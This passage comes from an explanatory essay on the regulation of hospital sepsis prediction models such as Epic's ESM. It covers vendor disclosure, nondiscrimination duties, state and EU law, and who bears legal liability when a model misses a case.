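| Accuracy before any treatment order, as well as overall | ESM v1's AUROC at Michigan was 0.87 over the whole stay and 0.47 before any order |
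| Results for each test site | ESM v2's PPV at the same sensitivity ranged from 13% to 26% |
| Patients whom the model cannot score reliably | Early ESM v2 scores without a blood count vary too much to use |
| Notice of each new version, with time for a silent run | Thresholds do not carry over from one version to the next |
| Stored scores and inputs, in a form the hospital can analyse | Without them the hospital cannot measure accuracy or trace a missed case |

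A large health system can probably negotiate for most of this information. A small rural hospital has little bargaining power against the vendor that supplies its whole record system, and may have no one who knows what to ask for. Certification gave both kinds of hospital the same information without negotiation. Small hospitals could regain some of that access by agreeing on standard contract terms through a purchasing group or state hospital association.

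The national hospital survey includes a new question on how much hospitals know about their models' development. Hospitals first answered it while HTI-1 still applied, so the next round may show whether they know less without the rule.

### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals. In a 2024 rule, the health department applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both predictive models and paper flowcharts. Hospitals have had to comply since 1 May 2025.

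The rule prohibits a hospital from discriminating through its use of such a tool. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use any of the six characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

Epic's sepsis model uses age, so a hospital that runs it has to consider the risk of age discrimination. In the Boston data, the model caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases among young adults than among patients over 69. This gap does not prove unlawful discrimination, because age is a real risk factor for sepsis and the model raised very few false alarms in young patients. But a hospital that knew about the gap could lower the alert threshold for younger patients, or at least tell clinicians that a low score is less reassuring in a young adult.

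The duty to look for problems depends on the model's inputs. A model that does not use race can still work badly for one racial group, as the deterioration index did for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. The general ban would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to search for the problem, which only testing by subgroup would reveal.

The department said it would judge "reasonable efforts" case by case. It may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or customised it, what the developer told the hospital about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. Localisation could count as customisation, so a hospital that retrains a model should record how the model performs in each patient group.

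HTI-5 makes this duty harder for hospitals to meet, because from 28 December vendors will no longer have to supply the source attributes, which stated whether a model used race, sex or age. ONC's leaflet presented these attributes as a way for clinicians to meet the duty. A hospital that asked its vendor in writing and received no answer would probably be in a better position than one that never asked.

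In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concerned gender identity, but the rule on decision support tools still stands. Nonalgorithmic (November 2026) describes the nondiscrimination rule as the only remaining federal minimum standard for tools that the FDA does not review. That standard is low because it covers unequal treatment but not accuracy. A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in every group could comply with it.

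### Voluntary guidance and state law

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The coalition also publishes a model card template, designed with HTI-1 in mind, that hospitals can ask vendors to fill in instead of drafting their own questions.

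The guidance puts most of the work on hospitals, and both it and the certification that the Joint Commission launched in June 2026 are voluntary. Hospitals would have a much stronger incentive to follow the guidance if the Joint Commission made validation a condition of ordinary accreditation, which they rely on for Medicare payments. However, many rural hospitals would struggle to comply without outside help.

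Some states have binding rules. In Texas, a law in force since September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI for recommendations about diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record, as long as they review what the AI produces and tell patients that they use it. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires health providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The emergency exception matters for sepsis, because many patients arrive too ill to read a notice.

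These laws help patients know that software played a part in their care, but they do not improve the software. Clinicians can review an alert that appears, but a missed case produces no alert to review, and ESM v1's missed cases were at least as serious a problem as its false alarms. California's best-known rule on AI in clinical communication covers messages written by generative AI, so it does not apply to risk scores.

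### How the European Union divides the duties

European device law has no equivalent of the four American conditions. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally a medical device, and its risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. A missed case of sepsis can kill, so a sepsis alarm probably belongs in one of the upper classes, and an independent notified body would have to assess it before sale. A hospital can build and use its own software without that assessment under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

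The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for devices that need this kind of outside assessment. It splits them between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market (here, the vendor), and the deployer, which uses it (here, the hospital). The vendor has to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, explain the system's accuracy and limits in the instructions, and monitor the system after sale. The hospital has to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the vendor if it finds a serious risk.

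The deployer also has to make sure that the input data are suitable, as far as it controls them, which would include input mapping. A hospital would be responsible for the error if it forgot to map its high-flow oxygen row, while the vendor would be responsible for errors in a mapping it supplied to every customer, as TPP did for QRISK2.

A deployer can become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies the system or changes its intended purpose. For example, a hospital might become a provider if it used a no-show score to decide who gets treatment. Local retraining does not count as a substantial modification if the vendor planned for it and the original assessment covered it. Retraining that the vendor had not planned for probably would count.

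| | United States from 28 December 2026 | European Union once the AI Act's duties for devices apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside review of a sepsis alarm before sale | Required in the FDA's view, but Epic's model is in use without it | Required |
| Vendor describes training data and accuracy | Only if the FDA reviews the product or a contract requires it | Required |
| Vendor monitors the model after sale | Only if the FDA reviews the product or a contract requires it | Required |
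| Hospital monitors the model | No general federal duty, apart from reasonable efforts against discrimination | Required, following the vendor's instructions |
| Hospital checks its input data | No specific federal duty | Required as far as the hospital controls the data |

The device law has applied since May 2021, but the AI Act's duties for medical devices have not started. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, and EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law, which could change the division of duties before those duties start.

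## Who is responsible when the model is wrong?

Regulation sets duties for vendors and hospitals, but it does not compensate a patient harmed by a bad score. In the United States, the patient or her family would have to sue. Suppose the 70-year-old woman from the opening example has sepsis, but her score never rises above 20. The hospital's threshold is 25, so no alert appears. Her blood pressure drops at 2:00. Nobody suspects sepsis until 7:00, when a nurse finds her confused. She gets antibiotics at 7:40 and dies two days later.

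Mello, a law professor at Stanford, describes a similar hypothetical case in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. A hospital's software missed a surgical patient's sepsis because his vital signs were already unusual before he developed it.

### What could have gone wrong

| Possible cause | Who controlled it | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model does badly on patients like her | Vendor | Results for similar patients at many sites |
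| Her oxygen treatment never reached the model | Hospital's analysts | Comparing the stored inputs with her chart |
| The threshold was too high for this hospital's patients | Hospital's managers | The hospital's own validation results |
| The ward was short of nurses, so nobody measured her vital signs for hours | Hospital's managers | Staffing records and the times in her chart |
| A doctor saw the warning signs and did not suspect sepsis | Clinician | Her notes and test results |

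Several of these can be true at once. A score of 20 would have set off an alert at the threshold of 14 that Michigan needed. If the hospital had also left out her oxygen row, either mapping the row or lowering the threshold might have been enough to set off an alert. Understaffing can look like a fault in the model, because the software keeps scoring the last vital signs anybody entered.

It is also possible that nobody made a mistake. A model set to catch 60% of cases misses the other 40% even when it works as designed, so one missed case is weak evidence that anyone was at fault.

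Telling these causes apart requires the inputs, the score and the model version from that night. Mello advises hospitals to keep all three, along with clinicians' reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Many hospitals may struggle to do this. Balonis (2026) reports in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* that half of 459 surveyed security, compliance and technology professionals could not produce, within one business day, a complete record of the data their AI tools had read. Balonis works for the security company that ran the survey, which asked about data access rather than stored scores, but a hospital that cannot reconstruct what its AI tools read is unlikely to have its stored scores in good order.

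### The claim against the clinician

In a negligence case, the family has to prove that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and thereby caused the injury. For a doctor, the traditional standard is what a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty would have done. A 2024 restatement of malpractice law, which judges may follow but do not have to, instead defines the standard as the care that medical providers regard as competent. Under that standard, a doctor could not defend waiting for the alert by showing that everyone on the ward did the same.

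Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a 2023 Alabama case, is the most relevant to doctors. Heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves.

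A family suing over a missed sepsis alert could make the same argument, and might not need to mention the software. The woman's low blood pressure was in the chart, and a competent doctor should have acted on it. Courts have generally been reluctant to excuse a doctor because a technician or manufacturer made a mistake, so a doctor could be blamed for a problem that began with an analyst's mapping error months earlier.

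The family's claim is harder to win if they argue that the doctor trusted the score too much. Models work better for some patients than for others, and Mello and Guha point out that this makes it difficult to prove that a physician should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient. At most hospitals, the doctor will never have seen how well the model performs by age group or diagnosis.

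### The claim against the hospital

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, which would include the nurse. It can also be negligent itself in how it chooses, sets up and maintains its tools.

Two cases in Mello and Guha's review resemble this situation. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that the hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. That can matter a lot, since many states cap malpractice damages or require an expert's opinion before the case can start. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, an error in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a fatal dose of morphine, and the claim was against the physicians, a technician and the clinic. An unmapped oxygen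 row is the same sort of mistake, because local staff configured a working product incorrectly.

Responsibility is hard to assign mainly because no court has settled how carefully a hospital must test a predictive model. A hospital that had not tested its model on local data could argue that skipping this step is common practice. That defence weakens as more hospitals test their models, and the plaintiff's lawyers could cite the Joint Commission's voluntary guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

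If a hospital tests its model, finds that a threshold of 25 misses half of its cases and keeps that threshold anyway, its own files will contain the best evidence for a family that sues. But the hospital can also show why it chose the threshold, for example because a lower one would have produced more alerts than its nurses could answer. A hospital that never tested its model cannot give such an explanation, and a jury may think that worse.

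For the hospital, the most important of Mello's questions about the surgical patient seems to me to be whether it told nurses to use the software only as a supplement. In that example, nurses had screened every patient for sepsis at the start of each shift before the software arrived. The patient whom the model missed was worse off than before if the hospital had dropped that check, but not if it had kept it.

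### The claim against the vendor

A manufacturer can be liable for a product with a defective design or an inadequate warning. It is uncertain whether a sepsis model counts as a product. Mello and Guha found courts reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object. One court dismissed design claims in a non-medical case partly because it did not consider algorithms to be products. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against software developers.

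None of the decisions that Mello and Guha describe involves a predictive model running inside a health record. *Lowe v. Cerner* comes closest, because Cerner (now Oracle Health) sold record systems. A court upheld the claim that a defective screen design in its software had led physicians to believe they had scheduled something for a patient when they had not. That fault was visible on the screen, whereas there is nothing to see when a model misses a sepsis case. Claims against AI developers still have no clear legal framework, according to HLC's 2026 legal outlook, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*.

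Even if a court treats the model as a product, the family has to show how and why it produced a wrong score, not only that it did. This usually means getting documents from the vendor and paying experts to interpret them. Most states also require the family to show that a reasonable, safer design was available.

Someone harmed by ESM v1 would have more evidence than most plaintiffs. Researchers have published specific criticisms of its outcome label and its inputs, and the plaintiff could readily point to the more accurate ESM v2 as the safer design. Epic could reply that it had offered ESM v2 and the hospital had not installed it. A patient whom ESM v2 missed would have no newer version to cite, and an expert would have to explain why many decision trees together gave her a score of 20.

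A claim about inadequate warnings may be easier because it depends on what the vendor knew and told its customers, and doesn't require examining how the model works. If a patient was harmed because staff relied on one of the early scores that Epic told Wong and colleagues to discard, the family's lawyers would want to know whether the hospital had received the same advice.

Federal approval can also protect a manufacturer by blocking some state injury claims over certain FDA-reviewed devices. Epic released its sepsis models without FDA clearance, so it could not rely on that defence.

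### Proving that the missing alert mattered

Whomever the family sues, they have to show that the patient would probably have lived if things had gone differently. Some rough figures show how difficult that is. Suppose 11 of every 100 sepsis patients die when treatment is late, close to the rate in San Diego before its alert, and earlier treatment would save one patient in 30, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. Earlier treatment would then prevent about 3.3 of the 11 deaths, so the chance that the delay caused any one of them is

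3.3 ÷ 11 = 30%

Courts normally require a probability of more than 50%. A claim about the alert is even weaker. If staff act promptly on 40% of alerts, an alert would have had a 12% chance of saving her (0.4 × 30%).

Individual cases can differ greatly from these averages. A five-hour delay is worse than a typical delay for a patient whose blood pressure was falling, and an expert could testify to that. Some states also compensate patients for losing a chance of survival, even if that chance was below 50%.

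Another problem, according to Mello, is that when clinicians do better with the software than without it, the vendor can argue that the patient would have fared no better if the hospital had never bought its product.

### How contracts move the cost

A contract between a vendor and a hospital does not bind the patient, but it can affect her case. In *Sampson*, the developer's licence gave physicians the final decision. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer partly for that reason and partly because the company was not a healthcare provider under Alabama law. A "clinician in the loop" clause can therefore help a vendor get a negligence claim dismissed.

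It fits a missed alert badly. The doctors in *Sampson* had a result they could have questioned, but when a sepsis model fails to alert, nothing prompts the doctor to make a decision.

An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Suppose a patient wins $1 million, and the model's design and the hospital's mapping each contributed half of the harm. In a state where a single defendant can be made to pay the whole award, the cost would fall as follows (ignoring any separate claim by the hospital to recover part of it from the vendor):

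| Contract | Patient can sue only the hospital | Patient wins against both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No indemnity | Hospital pays $1 million | Each pays $500,000 |
| Each side covers its own errors | Each pays $500,000 | Each pays $500,000 |
| Hospital covers the vendor's losses | Hospital pays $1 million | Hospital pays $1 million |

Mello and Guha recommend the arrangement in the second row, in which developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. The clause matters because it makes the vendor pay even when the law does not let the patient sue the vendor (first column). They also advise hospitals to specify how much insurance the developer must carry, and Mello adds that hospitals should make sure they are not bound by the disclaimers in a product's terms of use.

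Mello and Guha describe a buyer's market in which many developers compete for hospital contracts. A hospital can turn down a start-up's sepsis model, but it has less bargaining power with its record vendor because it cannot easily threaten to replace the system that holds all its charts.

Contracts can also restrict what customers say in public. The 21st Century Cures Act limits this by barring vendors of certified record systems from restricting communication about matters such as usability, security and users' experiences. Hospitals have published unflattering results for Epic's models.

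### What each side argues

Vendors tend to stress that the hospital configures the model and the clinician makes the decision. Epic made the first point in its 2021 dispute with the Michigan team over the threshold. The argument has merit because a vendor cannot see how many nurses are on a ward or who receives the alert. It applies to the threshold and the staffing in the woman's case, but not to a weakness in the model itself.

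*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to identify. This argument is only partly convincing, since a hospital can count how many of its own sepsis cases a model flagged without seeing inside the model. But a small hospital may need years to see enough cases, and no hospital can repair a design flaw that it finds.

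The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, published a framework on liability for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. According to Balonis's summary, physicians would be responsible for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise, and health systems for how they select, implement, govern and monitor the tools. The framework also states that a physician's oversight cannot make up for poor evidence or system design. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that it also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

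In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who used an AI product as intended when it injured a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose performance data. Organisations that require the use of a particular product should, in its view, be responsible for the product's harmful errors. A sepsis model that runs in the background is nearly always required in this sense, because doctors don't choose whether it runs.

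The AMA is defending its members' interests, but its central example is a real problem. An AI system can make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may have no way to check which data it received. The unmapped oxygen row is an example of this problem. But the proposed shield would be too broad if it protected a doctor who saw the woman's low blood pressure and did nothing because no alert had appeared. It could also leave some patients with nobody to sue if a state protected the doctor while its courts still refused to treat software as a product.

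Among scholars' proposals, Mello and Guha's contract terms come closest to placing liability on whoever has control. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that different parties are responsible in different cases and "you can't just hold the end user responsible". Hilbert also thinks courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do, a more optimistic view than the record in medical cases so far supports. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School warns that the parties may blame one another and that their contracts may already have shifted the liability, according to Medical Brief.

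### Localisation: when both sides shape the model

If responsibility follows control, the hospital is responsible for the unmapped row and the vendor for a weak design. Responsibility for localisation is harder to assign, because it combines the vendor's design and definition of sepsis with the hospital's records and mapping. Yang and colleagues observe that it is difficult to determine who is accountable when harm arises from the interaction of model design, local implementation and clinical use.

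Suppose doctors at one hospital have often failed to suspect sepsis in older patients who arrive confused but without a fever. Epic's definition leaves out cases that nobody suspected, so a model retrained on the hospital's records learns to treat such patients as low risk and gives the woman a low score. Either better records or a better definition would have reduced the harm.

An investigator can help separate the two contributions by running the woman's stored inputs through both the vendor's standard model and the local one. The two models' scores are not directly comparable, so the investigator sets each model's threshold to flag the same share of patients. If the standard model flags her and the local one does not, retraining caused the miss. If both miss her, the cause is more likely the design or the inputs.

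Even then, retraining may have been the right decision. Suppose that, of every 100 sepsis cases, the standard model catches 55, the local one catches 62, and 50 are caught by both. The local model then catches 12 cases that the standard one misses, and misses five that the standard one catches. The woman could be one of those five. It would be unreasonable to blame the hospital for a choice that helped more patients than it harmed, as long as it had compared the two models before switching and checked the results for older patients.

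When both sides contributed, many states let a jury divide the fault by percentage. The jury needs evidence to do this, and the vendor and the hospital each hold part of it. A contract could require both to keep the versions, training settings and inputs needed to repeat the test. That would help a patient more than a clause declaring in advance that the clinician is responsible.

### A fault that arrives with an update

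Now suppose the woman's score was low because a new version of the model misread her lactate result. The vendor introduced the fault, and at first only the vendor could have caught it. In the earlier example of 200 hospitals, one hospital with 50 sepsis cases would usually miss a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, while the pooled results would show it in about a week.

Responsibility should then shift as each party learns of the fault and becomes able to fix it.

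| When the patient is harmed | Who could have prevented it |
| --- | --- |
| Before enough cases have built up to reveal the fault | The vendor, by testing the update more thoroughly |
| After pooled results would reveal it, but before any warning | The vendor, by monitoring and telling its customers |
| Soon after the warning | Both, depending on how quickly the hospital can switch off the alert or install the fix |
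| Months after the warning, with the fix still not installed | Mainly the hospital |

*Ambrose* offers some support for the last row, since the complaint there was that the hospital had not updated its software. The hospital's share of responsibility would be smaller if the vendor had described an urgent safety fix as a routine release, or if installing the fix meant repeating months of local work.

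In the situation in the second row, a vendor that does not collect results from its customers can truthfully say it knew nothing. If courts asked only what the vendor knew, monitoring would increase its legal risk, much as testing can for a hospital. To avoid this, courts would have to ask what a vendor with hundreds of customers could reasonably have found out.

The same reasoning applies to hospitals still running ESM v1. Each hospital decides when to switch, and the published evidence is a good reason to do so. But Epic has already replaced v1 and could set an end date for it, so a patient whose sepsis v1 misses today has a complaint against both the hospital and Epic.
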